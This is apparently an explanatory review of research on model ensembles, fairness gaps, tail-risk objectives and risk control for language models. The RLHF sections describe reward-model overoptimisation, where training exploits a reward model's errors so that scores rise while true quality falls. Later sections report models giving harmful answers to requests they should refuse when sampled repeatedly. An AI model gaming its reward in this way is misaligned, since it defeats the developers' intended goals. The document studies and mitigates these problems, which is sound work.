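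These results are for FairFace, the dataset used to train the networks. At least one fairness measure changed significantly in four of its six tasks. Some gaps narrowed, but the largest changes were increases. The same networks gave broadly similar results on UTKFace, a second face dataset. On the chest X-rays, both the fairness changes and the gains in overall performance were smaller. When ensembles changed a gap, the change was usually larger with larger networks.

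Schweighofer and colleagues found that the accuracy of both groups rose significantly in all 15 tasks, so a wider gap doesn't mean that the disadvantaged group lost accuracy. No group had a significant fall in true positive rate or a significant rise in false positive rate.

In the age task, the ensemble correctly identified more of the older men but about the same share of older women, which widened the gap in true positive rates from 15.3 points to 17.1. It also misclassified fewer younger people of both sexes as older. This lowered the positive rate among women, but among men the additional correct identifications offset the drop in false positives. The gap in positive rates therefore widened too, even though the ensemble made fewer mistakes about both groups.

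The ensemble had a lower worst-group error rate in every task. Someone concerned with equal treatment could still object that it helped older men but not older women.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Ko and colleagues conclude that fairness emerges from averaging, while Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that averaging can reduce it. Their measurements are compatible. Both found that averaging raised accuracy for the worse-served group, but they defined the groups differently and used different measures of fairness.

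Ko and colleagues mostly compared classes chosen because a network did very well or very badly on them. Networks tend to disagree more about difficult classes, so this choice makes a large gain for the worst classes more likely. Photographs of a protected group, such as women, include both easy and difficult ones, and networks may disagree less about them than about photographs of the advantaged group.

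Schweighofer and colleagues measure disagreement by predictive diversity, which is the average log-loss of the separate networks minus the log-loss of the ensemble. Suppose two networks give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average log-loss is 0.399. The ensemble averages the two probabilities to 0.7, which gives a log-loss of 0.357, so the diversity is about 0.04. If both networks had given 0.7, the diversity would be zero.

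The convexity guarantee means that diversity can't be negative for any group, but the group with more diversity gains more from averaging. Among the tasks Schweighofer and colleagues examined most closely, diversity differed considerably between groups in those where averaging changed the fairness gaps, and very little in the others.

They tested this explanation by creating groups that differed in diversity. Networks had to distinguish T-shirts from shirts using pairs of images. In one group, each pair repeated the same image. In the other, each pair contained two different images of the same type of clothing, so different networks could learn to use different parts of the pair.

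| Measure | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| Gap in true positive rates | 8.0 points | 13.3 points |

The group with two different images received essentially all the benefit, and the other group's error rates didn't change significantly.

In a second test, the researchers varied how much of the extra image they replaced with random noise. When both groups got pure noise, averaging raised accuracy by 0.5 points and barely changed the gap in true positive rates. When one group got a clear second image, averaging raised accuracy by 3.0 points and widened the gap by 5.5 points.

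These experiments support the explanation better than the correlations in the face data do, because the researchers controlled the difference between the groups. But a second image adds diversity and also gives each network more evidence about the clothing, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of disagreement.

### Group-specific thresholds

A developer can often undo the widening of the gap without retraining the networks. A binary classifier normally gives a positive answer when the probability it assigns to that answer exceeds 0.5. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and co-authors introduced a method that uses validation data to set a different threshold for each group, so that the chosen gap stays below a target with as little loss of accuracy as possible.

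In the age task, Schweighofer and colleagues set the target to the average gap of the separate networks.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.4% | 15.3 points |
| Ensemble | 81.6% | 17.1 points |
| Ensemble with group thresholds | 81.8% | 15.7 points |

The thresholds removed most of the added gap and slightly raised accuracy. Ensembles suit this method because they are better calibrated, so changing the threshold has a more predictable effect. A single network's accuracy was almost the same at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, and the best threshold varied considerably between training runs.

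When the networks predicted gender, thresholds cut the ensemble's gap in positive rates between younger and older people from 14.2 percentage points to 5.5, and accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 91.1%. But thresholds set on FairFace worked less well on UTKFace, where the same gap fell from 18.1 points to 11.7, far above the target of 5.

The method requires the developer to know each person's group when making the decision. A developer can also close a gap without helping the worse-served group, by making the better-served group worse off. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a 2022 study of similar face tasks, by Dominik Zietlow and co-authors, in which standard fairness methods applied during training lowered accuracy for both groups.

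They also tried to improve fairness by giving the networks unequal weights in the average. Some weightings looked better on the chest X-rays in hindsight, but neither of their two methods for choosing the weights in advance significantly improved on a plain average.

### When one network beats the ensemble

The experiments so far compare an ensemble with a single or typical member. A developer with suitable test data may be able to find an unusually good member instead. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, changing only the random seed. They then tested the networks on photographs that were heavily pixelated or otherwise altered.

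| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, so a developer looking at mean accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one to another. Their accuracy on pixelated photographs varied more than 20 times as much and had no clear correlation with their accuracy on ordinary ones. Although the networks had been trained to the same average performance, how well each did on this harder set was largely a matter of chance.

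Averaging more networks improved accuracy on both ordinary and altered photographs. But on pixelated photographs, even the full ensemble of 50 never beat its best member.

The spread between the networks explains why. If their accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of 50 should be about 2.25 standard deviations above average. On ordinary photographs that is only a quarter of a percentage point, and averaging can easily improve accuracy by more. On pixelated photographs it is more than five points, which would give the best network an accuracy of about 25%.

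This result relies on hindsight. D'Amour and colleagues could identify the best network only because they had tested all 50 on pixelated photographs.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models for the specific abilities an application needs and choosing between them on that basis. A developer can still average models, but should include only those that pass. They also found that scores on different stress tests were often only weakly correlated, so a network chosen for accuracy on pixelated photographs may be no better than the others on blurred ones.

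Choosing a network by its accuracy on the worst-served group requires enough data about that group. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to diagnose skin conditions, again changing only the random starting values, and compared their accuracy on different skin types. On the 798 test images of skin type IV, the networks' accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain, although the researchers call this analysis exploratory. Skin type V had only 109 test images, and the differences between networks were no larger than expected from chance.

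## Experiments in language-model training: combined reward scores and tail objectives

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores.

A developer who worries about rare bad answers can combine several reward models' scores for each answer cautiously instead of averaging them. The developer can also change the training objective to give extra weight to the worst answers, prompts or groups of prompts.

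### How training exploits a reward model's errors

Training favours the answers with the highest scores, including any that the reward model overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the top score. The error would barely affect the results of a test on randomly chosen answers. If a developer generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), the chance of picking a bad one is 1%. With 1,000 answers, the chance is 63%.

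True quality therefore often rises at first and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

Training can also lead the language model to write answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, call an answer "unsupported" if it contains a word or word fragment that had zero probability of coming next in the reward model's training data. They compared the reward model's choice between two answers with that of a stronger model, which they treated as correct. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on.

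### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble of reward models can help if its members overrate different answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose three reward models score answer X at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and answer Y at 0.3, 0.3 and 1.5. The mean ranks Y above X, 0.7 to 0.6, while the minimum ranks X above Y, 0.6 to 0.3.

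| Combined score | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Y's scores have a variance of (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.8²)/3 = 0.32, so its penalty is 0.16 at λ = 0.5. Y has the higher mean, but X has the higher minimum and the higher penalised mean. The penalty reverses the choice only if λ is above about 0.31. At λ = 0.1, Y's penalised mean is still higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.60 for X.

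The three rules also differ in how far one faulty reward model can distort training. Suppose Y's true quality is 0.3 and the language model learns to push the third score even higher. The mean rises by a third of each increase, without limit, while the minimum stays at 0.3. With λ = 0.5, the penalised score peaks at 0.55 when the third score reaches 1.8, then falls because the variance grows with the square of the gap between the third score and the others, so under this rule the faulty model alone can never lift Y above X.

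But if the third reward model is right and the other two are wrong, both cautious rules reject the better answer. As with the anomaly detectors, we can't tell from the scores alone which reward model is correct.

The minimum is a worst case over reward models, not over answers or prompts. Training still maximises the average of the combined score.

### Testing the rules against a known truth

Coste and colleagues describe their work as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in RLHF. They followed a 2023 design by Leo Gao and co-authors, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges. Researchers treat its scores as the truth, so they can see when training starts to make answers worse.

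The gold model, which had 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers used these labels to train five much smaller reward models, each with 44 million parameters in the main tests. The five differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training examples. To imitate the frequent disagreement among human judges, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong in some experiments.

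They first used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. With correct labels, all three ensemble rules avoided overoptimisation and raised the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with single reward models. With 25% of the labels wrong, the gain reached about 75% (the abstract gives 70%), but the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean rule. The minimum and the variance penalty still prevented overoptimisation.

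They also trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers usually add a penalty to PPO that keeps the model close to its starting point. Without this closeness penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding the closeness penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score.

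Disagreement between the reward models helps to explain these results. When PPO maximised the mean score with noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores increased by about 2.5 times during training. With a variance penalty, it increased by only about 20%. One would expect this if training on the mean produces answers that only some of the models overrate.

All these comparisons use the average gold score. They show that caution about reward models can improve average quality, but an ensemble could raise that average without improving the worst 1% of answers. The percentages also depend on where the score's zero is set, because comparing pairs of answers determines only the differences between their scores.

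### When all the reward models are wrong

An ensemble gives little protection against an error that its members share. Suppose three reward models score a third answer at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, but its true quality is 0.3. The mean score is 1.5, the minimum is 1.4 and the variance is almost zero, so all three rules rank it above X.

Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors, whom Dai and colleagues cite, objected in 2023 that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble can overrate the same answers. The objection applies strongly to Coste and colleagues' design, since their reward models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels.

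One response is to give each ensemble member different data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) do this in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons of answers without a separate reward model. They split the comparisons into parts and train one language model on each. Apart from a correction for each model's scale, the ensemble gives every answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability any member gives it.

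For example, suppose one model gives answers P and Q a probability of 50% each, and another gives P and R 50% each. Only P has a minimum probability above zero across the two models, so the ensemble always answers P. To produce an answer, the ensemble draws from one model until it accepts a draw. It accepts each draw with a probability equal to the answer's minimum probability divided by the probability that model gives it. In this example, it always accepts P and always rejects Q or R, so it needs two draws on average. If the minimum probabilities of all answers added up to only 1%, it would need 100 draws on average, so the method is slow on prompts where the models disagree.

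Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over ordinary DPO in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But splitting the data leaves each member with fewer examples. Coste and colleagues trained every reward model on all the data because training on less makes each one less accurate. Training members on separate data also can't correct a bias present throughout the comparisons, such as human judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

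### The cost of pessimism

Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the minimum score can reduce performance because it is so conservative. Dai and colleagues object more broadly that ensembles and similar penalties also lower the scores of familiar answers, which the reward model can judge fairly well. Training may then miss the best of those answers.

Their alternative penalises only unsupported answers. During training, it gives the lowest possible value to any word or word fragment that has no probability in the reward model's training data. They prove that the method doesn't distort the values of the language model's remaining choices once the model uses only supported words. They report less overoptimisation in their experiments than with other methods.

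This is still a form of pessimism, because it rules out an unfamiliar answer even if people would prefer it. It also doesn't correct the reward model's errors on familiar answers. In the paper's test, the reward model disagreed with the gold model on about 24% of pairs with supported answers, so training can still exploit some of those errors.

### The worst answers to each prompt

A language model can answer a prompt well most of the time and still occasionally give a harmful answer. Sapana Chaudhary and co-authors proposed risk-averse RLHF in 2024 to make the harmful answers less harmful. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as taking the CVaR of the reward over possible answers to each prompt, then averaging these CVaRs over prompts. The reward includes a penalty for departing from the initial model, and the CVaR is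 taken over the lower tail because low rewards are the bad ones.

This objective differs from the CVaR over all answers. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. Every answer to the first has a reward of 0, and answers to the second have a reward of 6 or 10 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, the CVaRs for the two prompts are 0 and 6, so the risk-averse RLHF objective is their average, 3. The worst half of all answers are those to the first prompt, so the overall CVaR is 0. Raising the 6 to an 8 would increase the objective to 4 but leave the overall CVaR unchanged. The method therefore targets the worst answers to each prompt, but it doesn't give priority to prompts on which the model always does badly.

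Chaudhary's method needs a separate model for each α. Liu and colleagues instead train one model that takes α as an input, so a developer can choose a small α for medical advice and a larger one for creative writing. Each training step draws a value of α, and a second network estimates the threshold η in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for that prompt and α. This added about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time.

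They trained on five values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, and tested on values in between. In one task, a small language model (70 million parameters) completed film reviews, and its reward was the probability a classifier assigned to positive sentiment. The table gives the CVaR of this reward, so higher numbers are better.

| α in the test | Trained at α = 0.1 | Trained at α = 0.9 | One model for every α |
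|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The first two models swap ranks between α = 0.6 and α = 0.8, so the one with better worst answers does worse over a broader range. But their standard deviations over five training runs were about 0.25, which is smaller than the gap of 0.37 at α = 0.2 but much larger than the gap of 0.10 at α = 0.8.

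When the tasks were to avoid toxic text or harmful answers, the model trained at α = 0.1 did better than the one trained at α = 0.9 at all four test levels, so the same reversal didn't occur. Its lead at α = 0.8 is surprising because that level is much closer to 0.9, and it suggests that training at 0.9 had not found the best model for 0.9.

Unlike most researchers in this field, Liu and colleagues report the tail measure that they optimise. But they rely on automatic scores in both training and testing. If the scorer rates a harmful answer highly, that answer falls outside the measured tail, so training doesn't discourage it and the reported CVaR doesn't include it. They also used another language model to judge the answers, and the single model did about as well as models trained separately for each α. They reported this comparison as a win rate, which measures how often a model's answer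 is better, not how bad its worst answers are.

### Bundles of questions

For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace the reward model, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As explained earlier, maximising the CVaR of one such reward is the same as maximising the pass rate. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups several questions into a bundle, adds up the scores and applies a tail objective to the total.

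They also wanted to avoid a weakness of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers to a hard question are wrong, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from them.

RiskPO gives the most weight to the lowest fifth of bundle totals, less to the next three fifths and none to the highest fifth. Suppose a bundle has five questions, the lowest fifth of totals ends at 2, the highest fifth starts at 4, and the lowest fifth counts double. Totals of 4 or 5 have no penalty, a total of 3 has a penalty of 1, and totals of 2, 1 and 0 have penalties of 2, 4 and 6. Training makes every answer in a bundle, including correct ones, less likely in proportion to the bundle's penalty. Correct answers still get smaller penalties on average, because they raise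 their bundles' totals.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with RiskPO answered an average of 46.7% of questions correctly on the first attempt across six difficult mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for the best competing method. Some of the benchmarks are small. The 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so RiskPO's lead there of 6.7 points over the same competing method amounts to two problems.

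These scores are averages over questions. Ren and colleagues also report pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right. Pass@k depends only on the best of the k answers, so it can't show whether the model's worst answers have improved.

### Do bundles reveal a tail?

Adding scores can hide the failures that a tail objective should expose. In Ren and colleagues' formula, the questions in a bundle are drawn independently. Each score is therefore 1 with probability p, the model's average pass rate, and the total for B questions follows a binomial distribution that depends only on B and p. Raising p never lowers any quantile of this distribution, so a tail objective on the totals has the same goal as the mean objective, which is to maximise the average pass rate.

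This is another case of Holland's criterion collapse. It did not occur in the earlier example of tasks with two tests, because a model tended to pass or fail both tests in a task together, but independently chosen questions have no such connection.

Suppose a steady model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, while an uneven model always gets half of the questions right and the other half wrong.

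| Measure | Steady model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Correct answers in the worst fifth of five-question bundles | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pass rate on the worst fifth of questions | 50% | 0% |

The bundle totals can't distinguish the two models. If each bundle contained five answers to the same question, the totals could distinguish them, because the uneven model would get a total of zero on half of the questions.

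Larger bundles also bring the tail closer to the mean. The average pass rate is 50% for both models, and the pass rate within the worst fifth of bundles is 18% with five questions, 28% with ten and 43% with 100.

The training updates show the same problem. One more correct answer reduces the penalty more when a bundle's total is low, so a question gets extra weight when the model does badly on the other questions in its bundle. This weight doesn't depend on the question's own difficulty, so every question gets the same average weight over many random bundles. If the model has no chance of answering a question correctly, its wrong answers to that question still produce updates under bundling, but these average out to zero.

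RiskPO may still train better models. Two objectives with the same goal can produce different results after limited training, and Ren and colleagues argue that theirs helps by keeping the model's answers varied for longer. When they favoured the highest bundle totals instead of the lowest, the answers became less varied, and accuracy on the MATH set of mathematics problems rose from 52% to 54%, compared with 56% under RiskPO.

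The training curves show that RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same average reward on the training data, but RiskPO did much better on measures of the lower tail. Total rewards over independent questions can't produce this gap, because models with equal averages would have equal tails in those totals. The gap would make sense if the curves measured the tail of something else, such as each question's average reward over several answers.

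Ren and colleagues also varied the size of the bundles and measured the average accuracy on two easier benchmarks.

| Questions per bundle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.80% |
| 2 | 67.20% |
| 5 | 68.25% |
| 10 | 66.65% |

They attribute the decline after five questions to more answers sharing a single penalty, which dilutes the training signal. But they measured average accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how bundle size affects the hardest questions.

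### Groups defined by difficulty

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies group DRO to questions grouped by difficulty, which can keep the hard ones separate. The model answers each question eight times per round, and the method regroups questions during training by how often at least one of the eight answers is right.

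Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO were tested separately. Prompt-GDRO gives more weight to questions from groups with a high average training loss. Rollout-GDRO varies how many answers the model generates for each question, while keeping the average at four. In theory, the number of answers should be proportional to the square root of the variance in the group's training signal. If two equally common groups have variances of 1 and 9, their questions should get two and six answers respectively. Compared with four answers each, this reduces the average noise (variance divided by number of answers) from 1.25 to 1.

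The table gives pass@8 on mathematics and science benchmarks, with the relative gain over GRPO in brackets.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% (+9.7%) | 56.1% (+10.6%) |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% (+13.1%) | 62.3% (+10.6%) |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% (+9.0%) | 67.8% (+9.2%) |

The gains in pass@8 range from 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points. But pass@8 averages the best of eight answers over all questions, so it doesn't measure performance on the worst group, which is what the tail objective concerns. A model that answers a question correctly only 10% of the time has a 57% chance of getting at least one of eight answers right. Average accuracy per answer also improved on every benchmark, but it doesn't measure performance on the worst group either.

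For much of training, Prompt-GDRO moved weight towards groups of questions with fairly high pass@8 records, rather than towards the questions the model failed most often. This may be because it weights groups by GRPO's training loss instead of their failure rate, and the group with the most failures may not have the highest loss. When all the answers to a question are wrong, GRPO's relative rewards are all zero, so the question adds nothing to the loss except the penalty for departing from the initial model.

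The changing groups also make worst-group accuracy hard to interpret. The lowest group contains only questions that the model has solved less than 10% of the time, and any question that improves enough leaves it. Even if the model learned to solve most of these questions, the group's accuracy would stay low. The number of questions left in the group would be a better measure of progress.

Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in a small study on MATH. The share of correct first answers in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a version of group DRO that used class-based groups, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The class-based version therefore achieved about two thirds of Prompt-GDRO's improvement over GRPO.

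## Estimating the tail from limited tests

A test set contains few of the worst outcomes, so a tail objective is harder to measure than a mean. If a model's losses follow an exponential distribution, 1,000 test cases give a standard error of about 3% for the estimated mean and about 8% for the estimated CVaR at α = 0.01. Measuring that CVaR as precisely as the mean would take about 6,300 cases. If the losses followed a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3, which produces much larger extremes, matching the mean's precision would take about 130,000 cases.

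A noisy tail estimate can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose one model fails badly in 1% of cases and another in 0.5%, and the developer tests each on 300 cases. If all failures are independent, the worse model has fewer failures in about one in six such comparisons, and the two tie about as often. The same twofold difference is easy to detect when errors are common. With error rates of 20% and 10%, the worse model would look better in fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons.

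### Tests without failures

If a model's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A developer who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 tests with no failures, this upper bound is about 0.3%, which would allow about 3,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million queries a day. A single failure in the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

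A similar calculation applies to quantiles. The largest observed loss is below the 99% quantile only if every test case comes from the mildest 99% of cases, which has probability at most 0.99ⁿ for n tests. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so after 299 tests the developer can be 95% confident that the 99% quantile is no higher than the largest observed loss. The same confidence for the 99.9% quantile takes 2,995 tests. Neither bound limits how large losses beyond the quantile can be.

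These bounds apply only if the developer chose the model before the test. Suppose 20 models each fail in 1% of cases, and the developer tests them all on separate sets of 300 cases. Each model has a 4.9% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If the developer picks that model and applies the 3/n rule, the bound will be slightly too low. A simple correction divides the 5% allowance for error by the number of models, which raises the bound for 20 models from 3/n to about 6/n. The rule also fails if the developer fixes the failures found in a test and then reruns the same test.

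### Two agents with the same average

In the earlier example of question bundles, the steady and uneven models had the same average pass rate but failed in very different ways. This difference also matters when an agent has to repeat a task. Suppose a steady agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, while an uneven agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

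| Measure | Steady agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Eight successes in a row on a random task | 43% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Success rate on the worst tenth of tasks | 90% | 0% |

The steady agent has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, while the uneven agent always does so on the tasks it can do. The uneven agent is better for someone who needs the same task done reliably many times and can check first that the agent can do it. The steady agent is better for someone who can recognise a failure and try again.

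Like the bundle totals, a benchmark that runs each randomly chosen task once can't distinguish the steady agent from the uneven one, however many tasks it contains. Running each task twice can, because the steady agent's two results differ on 18% of tasks and the uneven agent's never do. With 20 tasks, there is a 98% chance that the steady agent's results differ on at least one. But for a fixed number of runs, repeating tasks means testing fewer of them, which makes the uneven agent's average less precise. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of that average is about one percentage point if every run is a new task and three points if each of 100 tasks is run ten times.

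Repeated sampling can reveal differences between language models that a single answer per request doesn't show. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely next word or word fragment at every step. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

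These percentages depend heavily on the automatic judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The judge's false-alarm rate can't have been that high for every model, since the judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, but it could have been higher for the others.

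### Quantile Risk Control

The 299-test rule uses only the largest loss. Quantile Risk Control, the method of Snell and colleagues, uses many of the observed losses to bound the whole distribution:

1. Run a model on n validation cases and sort its losses from lowest to highest. The sorted losses are called order statistics.
2. For each order statistic, calculate a lower limit on the share of all possible cases with a loss no higher than it. The limits depend only on n and the chosen confidence level, so the developer doesn't need to know the shape of the loss distribution.
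3. Join the limits into a confidence band. Between two observed losses, assume the higher one. Beyond the largest, assume the maximum possible loss.
4. Calculate the mean, a quantile or CVaR from this pessimistic distribution. The result is an upper bound on the true value.
5. To compare several models, divide the allowance for error by their number, repeat the calculation for each, and choose the model with the lowest bound.

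Suppose losses range from 0 to 1 and the largest of 299 is 0.4. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of all cases have a higher loss. The CVaR at α = 0.05 is then at most (0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.4)/0.05 = 0.52, which it reaches if 1% of cases have a loss of 1 and the other 4% in the tail have a loss of 0.4. If the maximum possible loss were 100, this bound would be 20.3. If there were no maximum, it would be infinite, but the bound on the 99% quantile would still be 0.4.

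The shape of the band also matters. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov method leaves the same margin at every quantile. With 500 validation cases, 500 candidate models and 95% confidence overall, this margin is 9.6 percentage points. The method therefore assigns the maximum loss to the worst 9.6% of cases, which makes it almost useless for CVaR at α = 0.10. Snell and colleagues instead use a version of the Berk-Jones method that allows for the smaller random variation of extreme order statistics and ignores the lower ones.

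One test used a model that lists the objects in a photograph. The candidates were 500 confidence thresholds for listing an object. The loss was the average of two error rates, the share of real objects missed and the share of absent objects listed. The table shows the tightest bound for each measure from 500 validation photographs and the loss on 1,500 others, averaged over 1,000 trials.

| Measure | Upper bound | Observed loss |
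|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| 90% quantile | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The bound on the mean is 15% above the observed value, and the bound on CVaR is about twice the observed value. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound on the same CVaR is 0.971, close to the maximum loss of 1.

Choosing a threshold by the right measure also made a large difference to the guarantees. On a task of recognising emotions in online comments, switching from the threshold with the best mean bound to the one with the best quantile bound lowered the guaranteed bound on the chosen quantile from 0.503 to 0.230, and raised the bound on the mean from 0.147 to 0.178.

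The guarantees are conservative. In the photograph experiment, the CVaR bounds never failed in 1,000 trials, although a 95% guarantee allows about 50 failures. Snell and colleagues point out that neighbouring thresholds produce very similar losses, so dividing the allowance by 500 corrects for more independent comparisons than the researchers made.

### Choosing prompts

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) applied the same bounds to the instructions that a developer adds to every user's query. They compared 20 such prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 validation queries. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of each answer, and a reward model rated its helpfulness. The researchers kept the prompts for which they could be 95% confident that the 92.5% quantile of toxicity was no higher than 0.05, then chose the one with the highest average helpfulness rating.

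On new queries, this prompt stayed within the toxicity limit. A developer who looked only at average helpfulness would have chosen the prompt with the highest average reward of all 20, which exceeded the limit even though it differed from this one by only a few words. The limit applies to a single quantile, so it still allows up to 7.5% of answers to be toxic to any degree.

### A bound for the next batch

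*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the excess caution by bounding the risk in a finite batch of future cases instead of the whole population. The n validation losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 intervals. If old and new cases come independently from the same distribution, every possible set of counts of the m new losses in these intervals is equally likely. With two old losses and two new ones, for example, there are six possible sets of counts, so the chance that both new losses exceed both old ones is one in six.

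The method places each new loss at the top of its interval and calculates the risk measure for every possible division. The 90% quantile of the results is a bound that holds with 90% confidence. When there are too many divisions to list, the method samples them at random.

Shi and colleagues used 200 validation cases and batches of 500 new ones, with a risk limit of 0.4 and a required confidence of 90%. For object recognition, the loss was the share of real objects missed. A model can lower this loss by listing more objects, but a longer list is less useful, so the best setting stays just within the limit.

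| Average of the 85% to 95% quantiles | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the risk and the limit | 0.309 | 0.066 |
| Trials within the limit | 100% | 90.4% |
| Objects listed per photograph | 5.1 | 3.1 |

The new method avoids the unneeded caution and shortens the lists by about 40%. A competing method based on large-sample approximations kept CVaR within the limit in only 84% of trials, below the required 90%. Such approximations are unreliable for a tail estimated from 200 cases.

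The guarantee holds only if the loss never rises as the developer increases a single setting, such as the maximum number of objects the model can list. A set of 20 prompts has no such order, so this version of the method can't replace Prompt Risk Control.

### Forecasting rare behaviour at a larger scale

The methods so far provide little information about failures rarer than about one in n. Estimating how often those failures occur requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples.

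They start from the fact that a query can have a small chance of producing an unwanted answer even if it didn't do so in the test. Their method forecasts the highest such probability p among many more queries:

1. Estimate p for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
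4. For n deployment queries, extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

The line is straight if the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of three forms that extreme values can approach under fairly general conditions. A straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. A behaviour that seems practically impossible in a small test could therefore be common for at least one query after release.

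Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, or up to 500,000 for the total risk. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific unsafe answer to each request. They compared their method with a log-normal model, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

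| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability (1,000 tests) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
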